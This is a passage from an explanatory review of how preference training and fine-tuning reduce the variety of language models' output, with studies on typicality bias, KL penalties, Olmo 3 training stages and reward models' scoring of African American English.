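The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". If several answers are equally good, only π₀^γ distinguishes them, and any γ above 1 makes the base model's most likely answers even more likely. With γ = 3, for example, two answers that began at 60% and 40% would end at about 77% and 23%. Many jokes about coffee are about equally good, yet Zhang and colleagues show a model telling the same one, about a coffee that got mugged, all five times it is asked. Their remedy, verbalized sampling, is to ask the model for several answers and the probability of each.

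To test for the bias, researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each answer for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the more predictable answer tended to receive the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 using Llama 3.1 405B's base model to measure predictability and 0.65 using GLM 4.5's, each with a standard error of about 0.07. An answer that was more predictable by one standard deviation of the differences between pairs had roughly a 59% chance of receiving the higher helpfulness rating.

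However, equally correct answers can still differ in quality. The regression on these pairs used predictability as its only predictor, so it did not control for length, clarity, completeness or grammar. A garbled sentence is both hard to predict and unhelpful, so a rater may mark it down without being biased towards familiar language. Length could also distort the measurement. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) found that very short texts appear less predictable than they are when a model scores them without the prompt, because the first few words are always hard to guess. One model's entire story, the single word "Silence", received an extreme score for this reason. Zhang and colleagues' formula includes the prompt, which should reduce the problem. But if raters liked longer answers and longer answers had higher average scores, the test would still attribute part of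 that preference to typicality.

Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log-likelihood per token (a token is a word or part of one), but the formula for γ uses the probability of the whole answer. Their α must therefore be divided by the number of tokens in the answer before it is used in the formula. With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, skipping this step gives γ = 6.7, which would be an enormous sharpening. For answers of 100 tokens, the correct α is 0.57/100, and γ is only about 1.06.

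This smaller exponent can still matter because whole answers differ greatly in probability. If two 100-token answers are equally good but one has an average log-likelihood per token 0.2 higher, its reward is about 0.11 higher, enough to win 53% of comparisons. At β = 0.1, training would roughly triple the odds of producing that answer rather than the other. This effect is similar to that of the 52.4% preference and could plausibly reduce variety, though it is far from the near-total collapse that γ = 6.7 suggests.

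Zhang and colleagues found the same tendency in four more preference datasets, using five base models to measure predictability. The preferred answer was the more predictable one in about 52% to 62% of pairs. They didn't match these pairs for correctness, so the more predictable answers may have been preferred because they were better. In one of the datasets, UltraFeedback, GPT-4 made the judgements instead of people, and the rates were 57.5% to 60.2%.

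If AI judges prefer predictable text, each round of training might teach the next judge to prefer it even more. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested for this effect in two families of small open models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, by having models from successive training stages choose the better of two short stories. In the best estimates, no trained model's preference for the more predictable story exceeded its base model's by as much as one percentage point. But the study used only ten story prompts, so it could not rule out an increase of about five points on the most unequal pairs.

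None of these tests compared dialect with standard English. Predictability to a base model is also only a rough measure of what a reader finds familiar. A model trained on little African American English may assign a low probability to a sentence that is ordinary to someone who grew up speaking it. If typicality bias depends on personal familiarity, a more varied pool of annotators would weaken the shared preference for standard wording, but much of that preference would remain if most of them have read far more standard English than anything else.

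### Why rare wording is cheap to drop

The KL penalty does little to protect rare ways of writing. It is a reverse KL, averaged over the trained model's own answers, and as Lambert notes, it penalises the model only where the model places probability. An answer the model has stopped writing therefore adds nothing to the average.

Suppose the starting model uses a dialect phrasing in 1% of its answers. If the trained model drops the phrasing and keeps everything else in proportion, its KL divergence from the starting model is ln(1/0.99), or about 0.01. If it uses the phrasing every time, the divergence is ln(100), or about 4.6. The KL penalty for dropping the phrasing is therefore less than 1/400 of the penalty for always using it.

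Dropping the phrasing entirely adds a penalty of about 0.01 × β and raises the average reward by 0.01 times the reward gap. It therefore scores better than leaving the phrasing at 1% whenever the gap is larger than about β. At β = 0.05, a gap of 0.096 is well above that threshold. The best solution still uses the phrasing in about 0.15% of answers, because the formula never reduces a probability to zero.

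Forward KL averages over the starting model's answers instead, and it grows without limit as the trained model's probability of giving any one of them approaches zero. *ARMOR*, a 2026 study of reinforcement learning for reasoning, tracked both quantities during training and reports that raising β shrank the reverse KL drastically, while the forward KL fell much more slowly. A developer who watched only the reverse KL could therefore think the model had stayed close to its starting point when it had lost some of its range. The measurements concern ways of reasoning, so they don't show how much dialect a model would lose.

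Lambert also writes that with reverse KL, reinforcement learning can strengthen one kind of answer without disturbing what the model knows about other things. A model may therefore lose little of its knowledge of a dialect. But when a prompt can be answered in two wordings, using one more often means using the other less.

### Preference collapse

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case in which minority preferences have almost no effect on a model's output. In their simplest example, preferences between two answers split 51% to 49%, and there is no KL penalty. The more popular answer has a slightly higher reward, so a model that maximises reward alone gives that answer every time.

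The penalty adds a second source of imbalance, the starting model. Suppose that model uses a dialect phrasing in 1% of answers and annotators prefer the phrasing by 60% to 40%. With a strong penalty (β = 1), the trained model still uses it in only about 1.5% of answers. With a weaker penalty (β = 0.1), the share rises to 37%, which is still a minority even though annotators prefer the phrasing. The strong penalty keeps the dialect rare because it preserves the starting model's tendencies, along with whatever variety that model had. This would happen even if the reward model predicted every preference perfectly.

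Xiao and colleagues looked for such lopsided starting points in two open models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, by having each model write two answers to a prompt and comparing the probabilities it gave them. In most cases one answer was overwhelmingly more likely than the other, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. Xiao and colleagues suspect that length explains part of this, because the probability of a text generally falls exponentially as the text gets longer. A tiny probability for one particular dialect answer also doesn't mean that dialect as a whole is unlikely, because it could appear in a vast number of different answers.

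Researchers disagree about whether the KL penalty is to blame. Slocum and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues say it is, whereas *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the pressure to the goal of maximising average reward and argues that the penalty opposes it. In the formula for π*, weakening the penalty makes an existing preference more dominant, which supports the second view on this point. But Xiao and colleagues are right that the penalty does not, in general, reproduce the annotators' proportions. It does so only when β = 1 and the starting model gives the answers equal probability.

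### Usefulness on average

A model that ignores a minority's preferences might still serve its users well overall. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how well a trained model serves its users by its distortion, which is the worst-case ratio of the highest average usefulness any model could achieve to the trained model's average. A distortion of 1 means that the trained model always matches the best possible average, and a distortion of 2 means that it could achieve only half of it.

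In their analysis, each user values each answer at some utility u between 0 and 1 and prefers A to B with probability σ(s · (u(A) − u(B))). The number s describes how reliably choices follow utilities. (Gölz and colleagues write it as β, but it is unrelated to the KL penalty.) If each user makes one comparison, no training method can guarantee a distortion below

(s / 2) · (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s))

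which is about 2.5 when s = 5. Some loss is unavoidable because a choice between two answers records little about how much the user cares.

A simplified version of their construction applies well to dialect. Suppose 15% of users value a dialect answer at 1 and a standard answer at 0, while the other 85% value the standard answer at 0.1 and the dialect answer at 0. With s = 5, the standard answer wins 53% of comparisons. RLHF would then amplify the preference for standard answers, although always giving the dialect answer would produce nearly 1.8 times as much average utility (0.15 against 0.085). The numbers are invented, and in reality the minority may well want standard English from a chatbot.

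Gölz and colleagues also found cases in which the distortion of RLHF grows exponentially with s once a KL limit applies. In their 2026 reply, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues trace this to a mismatch between the answers that annotators compared and the answers that the starting model writes. If annotators mostly judged answers that the model rarely produces, the reward model may be inaccurate for the answers it usually produces. When the two sets of answers have the same distribution, Oko and colleagues show that RLHF comes within a constant factor of the best achievable distortion. Their result assumes Bradley-Terry choices and a version of RLHF that caps extreme rewards. When the distributions differ, the loss grows in proportion to the logarithm of the mismatch, so it stays moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

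This is a good defence of RLHF for serving the average user, but average usefulness doesn't measure variety. If everyone finds two phrasings almost equally useful, a model that always writes the slightly better one has a distortion close to 1 and no variety. The average can also hide a badly served group. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) points out that a guarantee for the whole population need not hold for any group within it. In its example, two equally large groups each value only the answer that the other finds worthless. Any single mix of the two answers achieves half the possible usefulness, while a model that can tell the groups apart achieves all of it.

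### Where real training departs from the formula

The formula applies when the model has reached the best possible solution and the reward model matches the annotators' choices exactly. Both assumptions are doubtful for a preference as small as 52.4%. A lead of that size would be two standard errors above an even split only after about 1,700 comparisons of the two phrasings. In ordinary preference data, the answers containing them would also differ in accuracy, length and tone. The reward model might miss the preference, or exaggerate it if the favoured phrasing often appeared in better answers.

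Stopping early also keeps the trained model closer to its starting point than the formula predicts. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that this reduces the bias, although training still moves the model towards the same lopsided solution. Values of β are not comparable between projects, because doubling every reward has the same effect on the best solution as halving β.

The penalty used in training may also differ from the one in the formula. Developers may clip extreme values of log(π / π₀) to keep training stable, and *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) shows that this changes the objective in a way more data does not correct. Even a correct penalty may not be enough when the reward model is wrong. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) argues that both DPO and PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, can exploit errors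 in learned preferences despite the penalty.

The formula also treats each prompt separately. In practice, one network answers every prompt, so what it learns from one can affect its answers to others. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) reports training models on data with a known balance of opinions. On questions the data covered, the models' answers were more lopsided than the data. On questions it did not cover, their answers moved towards the majority opinion in the data. The amplification did not come from always taking each model's most probable answer, and letting the models reason before answering generally reduced it.

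Those experiments support the idea that training can amplify an imbalance, but they measured opinions rather than wording. The sequence of training methods affected amplification more than the choice of model did. Collapse isn't inevitable. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models' answers on some datasets are more varied than the human answers they are supposed to match.

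## Which stage of training narrows the language of a model?

Finished assistants tend to give less varied answers than their base models, but preference training is only one of the steps in between. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) cites earlier studies that attributed the loss of variety to different steps, such as DPO in storytelling and supervised fine-tuning in reasoning.

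### How researchers measure variety

The simplest measures count words. One, EAD, counts the different sequences of one to five tokens in a set of answers and adjusts for length, since longer texts contain more sequences. Self-BLEU measures how many words and phrases the answers share, on a scale from 0 to 100, so a low score means more variety.

To measure grammatical variety, researchers parse the sentences and count the constructions. They can then use the Shannon index, which ecologists use for the diversity of species:

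H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of construction i. If a model uses two constructions equally often, H is 0.69. If it uses one 99% of the time, H is 0.056, and if it drops the rarer one, H is 0. Losing a rare construction therefore barely changes H.

To measure diversity of meaning, researchers use an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar content get similar lists. Diversity is the average distance between the lists of any two answers, where 0 means all the answers have the same content.

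These measures can give different results. The standard and African American English answers about foggy glasses share few word sequences but give the same explanation, so a count of shared word sequences would rate them as different, while an embedding model might rate them as nearly identical. A model could also replace the dialect answer with several standard paraphrases and score about the same on both measures, so a general diversity score is weak evidence about dialect.

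The two measures can disagree widely. Karouzos and colleagues found that the EAD score for stories rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in one finished model, while the embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. They conclude that tuned models use varied wording for much the same content. Repetition may also contribute, because a base model that repeats itself within each story will have a low EAD score even if its stories have nothing in common.

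Which answers researchers compare also matters. Diversity within a prompt is low if a model explains why glasses fog up the same way every time. Diversity across prompts is low if it uses the same phrases and structure in answers about glasses, taxes and poetry. A model can have one problem without the other.

### The early result

By 2023, researchers already suspected that reinforcement learning narrows a model's language. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites several studies in which it reduced the variety of a model's output, and suggests that the switch from imitating text to maximising reward was partly responsible.

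In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023), Robert Kirk, Ishita Mediratta and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models to summarise text, some with supervised fine-tuning alone and some with RLHF using the PPO algorithm. (Robert Kirk is not the Kirk who led the PRISM study.) The RLHF models' summaries varied less in wording and meaning, both among summaries of the same text and across different texts. But the RLHF models coped better with unfamiliar kinds of input.

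This comparison of RLHF with supervised fine-tuning is better evidence about preference training than a comparison with a base model would be. But because the starting point was a fine-tuned model, it doesn't show how much variety fine-tuning had already removed.

### Olmo 3, stage by stage

Karouzos and colleagues measured both losses in Olmo 3, whose developers released a copy from every stage of training. The researchers studied 13 versions with 7 billion parameters, all trained from one base model, on 15 tasks, including summaries, stories, mathematics, code and the PRISM prompts. They generated 16 answers to each prompt and measured the embedding distance between them.

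The models belong to three lines. In fine-tuning, the Think models learned step-by-step reasoning by imitating about 2.3 million examples from two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. They then went through DPO on about 200,000 preference pairs, followed by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The Instruct models went through the same three stages, but their 2.2 million fine-tuning examples came from a wider range of sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. The RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

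The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity. The single-task rows are calculated from the distances that Karouzos and colleagues report.

| Models and task | Fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, all 15 tasks | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct, all 15 tasks | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Instruct, stories | −49 | −9 | −4 | 37% |
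| Instruct, PRISM prompts | −65 | −11 | −1 | 22% |
| Instruct, news summaries (XSum) | −37 | −44 | 0 | 18% |
| RL-Zero, all 15 tasks | none | none | −7 | 93% |

On average, fine-tuning removed more variety than DPO in both model lines that used DPO. DPO still accounted for about a third of the Instruct models' total loss of variety, and it removed more than fine-tuning did on XSum. On stories, where unusual language matters most, DPO removed much less than fine-tuning.

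The fine-tuning data made a large difference. The Instruct line started from the fine-tuned Think model rather than the base model. The Think model had only 38% of the base model's diversity left, and fine-tuning on examples from more sources raised this to 62%. So fine-tuning can restore variety as well as remove it. Karouzos and colleagues advise developers who want varied output to avoid imitating only one or two models.

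The order of the stages makes these percentages harder to interpret. The Think models had little variety left when DPO began, which may be why DPO removed so little. If developers had applied DPO directly to the base model, it might have removed far more, and fine-tuning would then have looked less harmful, but the study has no model trained that way.

The finished models also performed much better than the base model. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model answered 56% correctly on the first attempt, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct. An AI judge preferred the finished models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. The RL-Zero models, whose training included no reward for good writing, kept nearly all their variety in stories, but the judge preferred their stories only about half the time.

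Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers. To separate this from real narrowing, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity again using only correct answers. About 57% to 64% of the loss remained in mathematics and 83% in tasks with strict formatting instructions, but less than 10% on one of the coding tests. Stories and dialect have no answer key, so this method can't show how much of their lost variety was worth keeping.

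### Imitation and rare patterns

In *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026) fine-tuned six models on Alpaca, a popular set of instructions and example answers, with no preference training afterward. Three of the models, OLMo-2-13B, Mistral-12B and Pythia-12B, had only been pretrained before this.

On short writing instructions, OLMo's Self-BLEU score rose from 13.9 to 45.0, meaning its answers to the same prompt shared far more words and phrases. The other two pretrained models changed by similar amounts, while an AI judge's quality scores rose. Imitation alone can therefore make a model's wording much more uniform. The one exception among the six models was Qwen-3-8B on stories, whose output became slightly more varied. Qwen-3-8B had already been post-trained, and it still tended to reason step by step even without the usual chat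 format.

Klypa and Cherednichenko suggest two causes. A model may forget some of what it learned in pretraining, and it may learn the common patterns in the examples while neglecting the rare ones. The second matters for unusual language because the model can fit the data well without learning an odd style that appears in only a few example answers.

They tested this by changing the training objective. Standard fine-tuning minimises −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the next token in the example. Focal loss multiplies this by a weight:

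−(1 − p)^γ · log p

Focal loss with γ = 2 gives a weight of 0.01 to a token that the model already assigns a probability of 0.9, and a weight of 0.81 to a token at 0.1. Training therefore concentrates on tokens the model does not yet expect. Focal loss alone lowered OLMo's score from 45.0 to 29.0. A method designed to reduce forgetting lowered it to 27.0, and TOFU, which combines the two, lowered it to 21.3. TOFU undid about three quarters of the increase from ordinary fine-tuning, while the quality score fell from 4.3 to 4.1 out of 5.

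These results fit the explanation but do not prove it. Both methods discourage a model from becoming too confident, which would make its output more varied even if no rare pattern from the examples survived. A direct test would be to put a known number of unusual sentences into the fine-tuning data and count how often the model writes similar ones afterwards.

### Two generations of news writing

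Neither of these studies looked closely at grammar. In *More Aligned, Less Diverse?*, Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues (2026) gave models New York Times headlines and the first three words of each article, and had them write the opening paragraph. The older models were base models from 2023 (LLaMA, Falcon and Mistral), and the newer ones were tuned to follow instructions, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5. They analysed the sentences with the English Resource Grammar, a detailed set of rules for English that linguists have developed over many years.

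The newspaper's own paragraphs used the widest range of constructions and changed little between 2023 and 2025. The older models used a narrower range, and the newer models used the narrowest. The older models used a more varied mix of word types (such as a verb that takes an object) than the journalists did, but the newer models used a less varied mix than the older ones.

Sentences of 15 tokens or fewer made up about a third of the journalists' writing and 35% to 39% of the older models', but only 1% to 4% of the newer models'. Sentence fragments fell from at least 10% in the older models to 2% in the newer ones.

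The English Resource Grammar is a formal description of English designed to reject strings that are not well-formed. It could analyse 93% to 95% of the journalists' sentences, 96% to 98% of the older models' and about 98% of the newer models'. The slightly higher rate for the newer models than for the journalists suggests that these models write in a more regular style. It doesn't show that they avoid dialect, since newspapers contain little of it and the rejected sentences may simply have been complicated.

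However, the two groups of models received different prompts. The base models continued the text, while the instruction-tuned models were told to act as professional journalists and write one paragraph of several sentences, with no title or bullet points. Those instructions alone could discourage fragments and very short sentences. The groups also differed in age, size, developer and training data. In the closest match, between two Mistral models with 7 billion parameters, the share of short sentences fell from 38% to 4%, but the prompts still differed, and the newer model had received other training besides preference training.

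### A study that found no significant difference

Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, reached the opposite conclusion, that tuning isn't the source of the familiar AI style. He counted how often 24 features, such as semicolons, bullet points and "in conclusion", appeared in 1,000 texts from each of 13 models. He divided each feature's frequency by its frequency in a large sample of the kind of text used for pretraining. A ratio of 10 means that the feature is ten times as common in the model's texts as in the sample.

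Four of the base models had a matching instruction-tuned version. The table shows the average ratio across features.

| Model | Base | Tuned | Change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 8.08 | 104.60 | +1,194% | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.97 | 10.87 | +174% | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.39 | 10.64 | −14% | 0.89 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.94 | 6.98 | +138% | 0.46 |

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if tuning had no effect, and researchers usually treat values below 0.05 as significant. All four p-values here are well above 0.05. Mahapatra concludes that tuning does not make the style worse.

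The averages give a different impression, since three of the four rose sharply. With a p-value of 0.26, the test could not rule out chance, but this does not show that tuning has no effect. The test was also unlikely to detect an effect, because the features vary so much that even a large one could fail to reach significance. A single feature can dominate the average. The tuned OLMo model used headers about 2,097 times as often as the pretraining sample, where they were extremely rare. If the average covers all 24 features, headers alone contribute about 87 of the 104.6.

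The study also shows that base models can have marked stylistic habits, since the base version of Llama 3.1 8B had a higher average ratio than the tuned version. Mahapatra's explanation is that all 15 prompts asked for formal exposition on topics such as remote work or cryptocurrency, while the pretraining text covers every genre. Headers and lists are more common in reports than in novels, so a model that imitated human reports perfectly would still have high ratios. Human answers to the same 15 prompts would be a fairer baseline.

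His result also doesn't contradict the losses in Olmo 3, because the two studies measured different things. For example, a model could use semicolons as often as people do and still write the same essay every time.

### Which comparisons isolate preference training

Many comparisons of base models with finished assistants attribute the effects of every training stage to RLHF. In *Creativity Has Left the Chat* (Mohammadi, 2024), for example, the base version of Llama 2 completed the phrase "Grace Hopper was" in many ways, while the chat version's 200 completions fell into distinct clusters. Mohammadi attributed the difference to RLHF, but the chat version had also had supervised fine-tuning.

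| Study | What it compares | What it can show about preference training |
|---|---|---|
| Robert Kirk and colleagues | Fine-tuning alone and RLHF | Its effect beyond fine-tuning, on summaries |
| Karouzos and colleagues | Successive stages of Olmo 3 | The effect of DPO after fine-tuning |
| Klypa and Cherednichenko | Models before and after fine-tuning | Nothing directly, but it shows that narrowing can happen without it |
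| Mahapatra | Base models and their tuned versions | Only the combined effect of all tuning |
| Gude and colleagues | Older base models and newer assistants | Very little, since many other things differ |
| Mohammadi | Llama 2 before and after all tuning | Only the combined effect of all tuning |

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, came closer to a controlled experiment by training models on the same one-sided data with supervised fine-tuning, DPO or RLHF. Their questions described everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, such as one favouring the individual and one favouring the group, and they trained each model to favour one side. With all three methods, the models increasingly chose that side when the prompt expressed no preference, even on topics left out of training. With supervised fine-tuning, this shift appeared within a small fraction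 of the first pass through the data.

The models also became worse at taking the other side when told to, mainly because they could no longer recognise which answer matched the instruction. Extra training on that skill restored much of the lost ability without much changing their usual answers. Most measures of diversity don't distinguish between what a model usually writes and what it can write when asked. If a model normally answers in standard English, a low diversity score for those answers doesn't show whether it can still write in African American English on request.

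These experiments concerned values rather than wording, and the data favoured one side in every example unless the researchers added disagreement. Still, they suggest that one-sided data can narrow a model whichever training method developers use. If all the example answers are in standard English, training a model to imitate them could narrow its language about as much as using annotators who always choose standard English.

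### Variety among good answers

Less diverse output is not always worse for users. In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that variety has little practical value unless the answers are also good. They tested Llama models from different stages of training on 108 open-ended programming tasks and 100 story prompts. They counted only programs that ran without errors, and treated two programs as different only if they produced different outputs.

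Shypula and colleagues found that preference-tuned models produced more variety among working programs overall because many more of their programs worked, although the working programs were less varied as a group. Suppose a base model writes 100 programs, of which 20 run and all 20 do different things. If a tuned model writes 100 programs and 80 run, but half of those duplicate others, the user still gets 40 different working programs instead of 20.

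Stories are harder to judge this way. Shypula and colleagues had an AI judge rate each story's quality, and pairs of low-quality stories added less to the total score. If the judge marked a story down for its dialect or odd style, losing that story would barely lower the score. A measure that counts only good answers therefore depends on the same taste that is suspected of filtering out unusual language in preference training.

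Tuned models may also put several views in a single answer. Asked whether a city should ban cars, a base model might argue for a ban in some answers and against it in others, while a tuned model might give both cases every time. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) calls the second approach Overton pluralism, meaning that one answer covers the whole range of reasonable views. It contrasts this with distributional pluralism, in which a model gives each answer as often as a population would. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) used a separate label, "both", for answers that present the two sides of a question. If a model always gives such answers, they vary little from one to the next, even though each reader sees more views.

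Dhingra (2026), in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, writes that current models favour answers that combine several views over variety between answers. This can be a good trade-off for opinions, but it works less well for language, because a single answer can explain two views but is usually written in one dialect and style.

### What annotators' preferences can explain

Some of the narrowness is present before any tuning. The 2023 base models that Gude and colleagues studied used a narrower range of constructions than journalists did. No annotator had compared those models' answers, so the cause must lie in pretraining, the prompts or the way the researchers generated the text.

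Decoding settings, which control how a model picks each token, can remove rare wording by themselves. A temperature of T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results. At 0.6, the temperature Karouzos and colleagues used, a dialect word with a 1% chance against a standard word with 99% falls to about 0.05%. They also set top-p to 0.95, which keeps only the most likely tokens that together cover 95% of the probability, and would exclude the dialect word in this example. They used the same settings for every model, so the settings alone cannot explain the differences between stages. But the recommended temperature for the Olmo 3 base model is 1.0, which would probably have made its answers even more varied.

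Fine-tuning on imitation examples is the stage with the strongest evidence of narrowing a model's language. It caused the largest average loss of variety in the Olmo 3 models that went through it, and Klypa and Cherednichenko saw wording become more uniform without preference training. Annotators may still have had an indirect influence. Many of the Olmo 3 examples came from GPT-4 and other finished assistants, and OpenAI had trained GPT-4 with RLHF. If GPT-4's annotators preferred certain wording, that preference could have reached Olmo 3 through its fine-tuning data.

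Preference training appears to narrow a model's language somewhat further. Robert Kirk and colleagues found less variety after RLHF than after fine-tuning alone, and DPO removed between 4% and 23% of the base model's diversity in the two Olmo 3 lines. These losses fit the theory that training amplifies small preferences. But the Olmo 3 preference pairs did not record human choices (a GPT model judged some of them), so the losses in those models cannot be attributed directly to human annotators.

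To measure the annotators' share of the narrowing, researchers would need to train copies of one model on the same examples, with the same method and settings, and change only who compares the answers. None of these studies did that.

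## Do reward models and trained models disfavour dialects?

General measures of variety are weak evidence about any one dialect, so researchers have also tested models on dialects directly. They have looked at whether a model understands a dialect, whether a reward model scores it lower, and whether a chatbot writes it. These outcomes are separate, since a chatbot could understand a question in African American English and still reply in standard English. Annotators' preferences most directly affect the reward model's scores, and they change what a chatbot writes only if training passes that effect on.

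### Seventeen reward models on translated text

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American English. They started with RewardBench, a collection of prompts that each come with a better and a worse answer. Removing the programming questions left 1,843 prompts, mostly in standard English. They translated the prompts and answers into African American English with software that applies fixed rules, which speakers of the dialect had checked. Ten rules change grammar (such as dropping "is") and ten change spelling to reflect pronunciation.

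The researchers first tested whether each of 17 reward models still scored the better answer higher when the prompt and both answers were in dialect. All 17 were less accurate than in standard English, by 1 to 7 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. Average accuracy fell from about 78% to 74%. In one example, a user asks for a partner's iPhone PIN. The reward model preferred a refusal when the question was in standard English, but preferred an answer giving the number 1234 when the question was "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

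Both answers in this test were in dialect, so a general penalty for dialect would have lowered both scores and cancelled out. The drop in accuracy therefore reflects poorer understanding of dialect. To look for a penalty, Mire and colleagues compared the scores for the standard and dialect versions of each answer. All 17 reward models scored the standard version higher on average. The effect sizes (the average difference divided by its standard deviation) ranged from 0.44 to 1.03. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

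They then checked whether the dialect of the user's prompt mattered, and it made little difference. When the prompt was in African American English, all 17 reward models still scored a standard English reply higher, with an average effect size of 0.57, compared with 0.62 when the prompt was in standard English. This test is the closest to RLHF, where a reward model scores different answers to the same prompt. If the result holds for natural dialect, training with these reward models would push a chatbot to answer dialect speakers in standard English.

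### The same comparison on human-written pairs

Mire and colleagues also used 2,365 pairs of texts written by people. Most were tweets in African American English that crowdworkers had rewritten in standard English. For the other 346, speakers of the dialect wrote the matching version. On these pairs, only six of the 17 reward models favoured standard English, while nine favoured the dialect. A positive effect size in the table means that the standard version scored higher.

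| | Translated pairs | Human-written pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | Answers in standard English | Tweets and other texts in African American English |
| Source of the other version | Software rules | People |
| Reward models favouring standard English | 17 | 6 |
| Reward models favouring the dialect | 0 | 9 |
| No significant difference | 0 | 2 |
| Range of effect sizes | 0.44 to 1.03 | −0.65 to 0.34 |

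Mire and colleagues put more weight on the translated pairs than on the tweets, because tweets are unlike chatbot answers and came without prompts. Reward models are designed to score an answer together with its prompt, and nobody knows how leaving the prompt empty affects the score. The researchers also found that nine of the 17 reward models tended to give lower scores to human-written texts with stronger signs of African American English, but those texts also differed in subject and tone.

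The translated pairs have their own problem, because the dialect in them may not resemble how anyone speaks. When dialect speakers rated the output of the spelling rules, they gave it 4.69 out of 5 for keeping the meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness. *DialectLLM* (Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues, 2026) says that rule-based methods, including the grammar rules that Mire and colleagues used, often exaggerate a dialect's features. It also examines a newer method, in which a language model applies rules from an atlas of English varieties. The Irish English this method produced included the phrase "such a mess right now more good" and a "thou" that Irish annotators called archaic. A reward model that marks down such a sentence may be responding to bad writing.

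Both sets of pairs also confound dialect with whether the text was original or rewritten. The originals were in standard English in one set and in dialect in the other, so a reward model that slightly favoured original text would produce some of this pattern even if dialect had no effect on its scores.

Translated text may also be too easy in some respects. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) cites research in which synthetic dialect understated the effects of real dialect. Both criticisms can be true, because rules can crowd too many grammatical features into a sentence and still leave out the slang and idioms that make real dialect hard for a model. Translated data could then overstate how much reward models penalise dialect and understate how badly they understand it. A better test would have dialect speakers write answers to ordinary chatbot prompts in both varieties,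 which Mire and colleagues also recommend.

### Preferences that change with the task

For one test in *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) used reasoning problems rewritten by speakers of African American English instead of rule-based translations. Yang gave ten reward models each problem in both standard English and the dialect, followed by the same correct answer. If the models scored only meaning, the two scores would be equal. For eight of the ten, the average scores differed significantly between the two varieties, but which variety scored higher depended on the task. Averaged across the reward models, scores were 0.43 higher for standard English on algorithm problems, but higher for the dialect by 0.08 on logic problems and 0.14 on planning problems. The difference for mathematics was not significant. All the effect sizes were small, at 0.25 or less.

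The starting model also mattered. Reward models from the research institute AI2 favoured standard English by 0.41 when built on a base version of Llama 8B, but favoured the dialect by 0.19 when built on an instruction-tuned version.

Yang then scored single words and word fragments as answers to the question "What, in one word or subword, is the greatest thing ever?" Some, such as "wanna" and "lil", appeared only in the dialect texts, while others, such as "calculate" and "regardless", appeared only in the standard ones. The dialect items scored higher on average than the standard items. The test is odd because "regardless" is a poor answer to that question in any variety of English, but it gives no sign of a penalty on dialect words themselves.

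These results weaken the simple explanation that annotators dislike dialect and reward models learn to penalise it. If that were so, dialect words should score low wherever they appear, and the penalty should not reverse between an algorithm problem and a planning problem. A narrower explanation could still be right, in which annotators accept casual language in one setting but object to it in another, and the reward model learns the difference.

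Yang's main comparison also has limited relevance to training, because it varied the dialect of the question and kept the answer the same. RLHF uses only the score differences between answers to the same prompt, so a lower score for a dialect question does not by itself push the chatbot towards standard English. Mire and colleagues made the more relevant comparison, between dialect and standard English answers to the same question, but they used translated text.

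The evidence of a penalty is clearer for AI judges. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), models rated tweets from one to five on traits such as intelligence and sophistication. In 91.7% of the comparisons on positive traits, tweets in standard English received high scores more often than tweets in dialect. The bias was stronger when a model saw both varieties together. Judges in AI feedback usually see two answers together, so they may penalise dialect more than a test with one text at a time would suggest. However, rating how intelligent a tweet sounds is a different task from choosing the more useful answer.

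*Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) compared reward models' scores for identical content in several languages. English got the lowest scores, and Hindi, Arabic and Hebrew got some of the highest, so a reward model does not necessarily score the most common kind of text in its training data highest. One possible reason is that reward models detect more faults in the languages they handle best.

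### Understanding dialect before and after tuning

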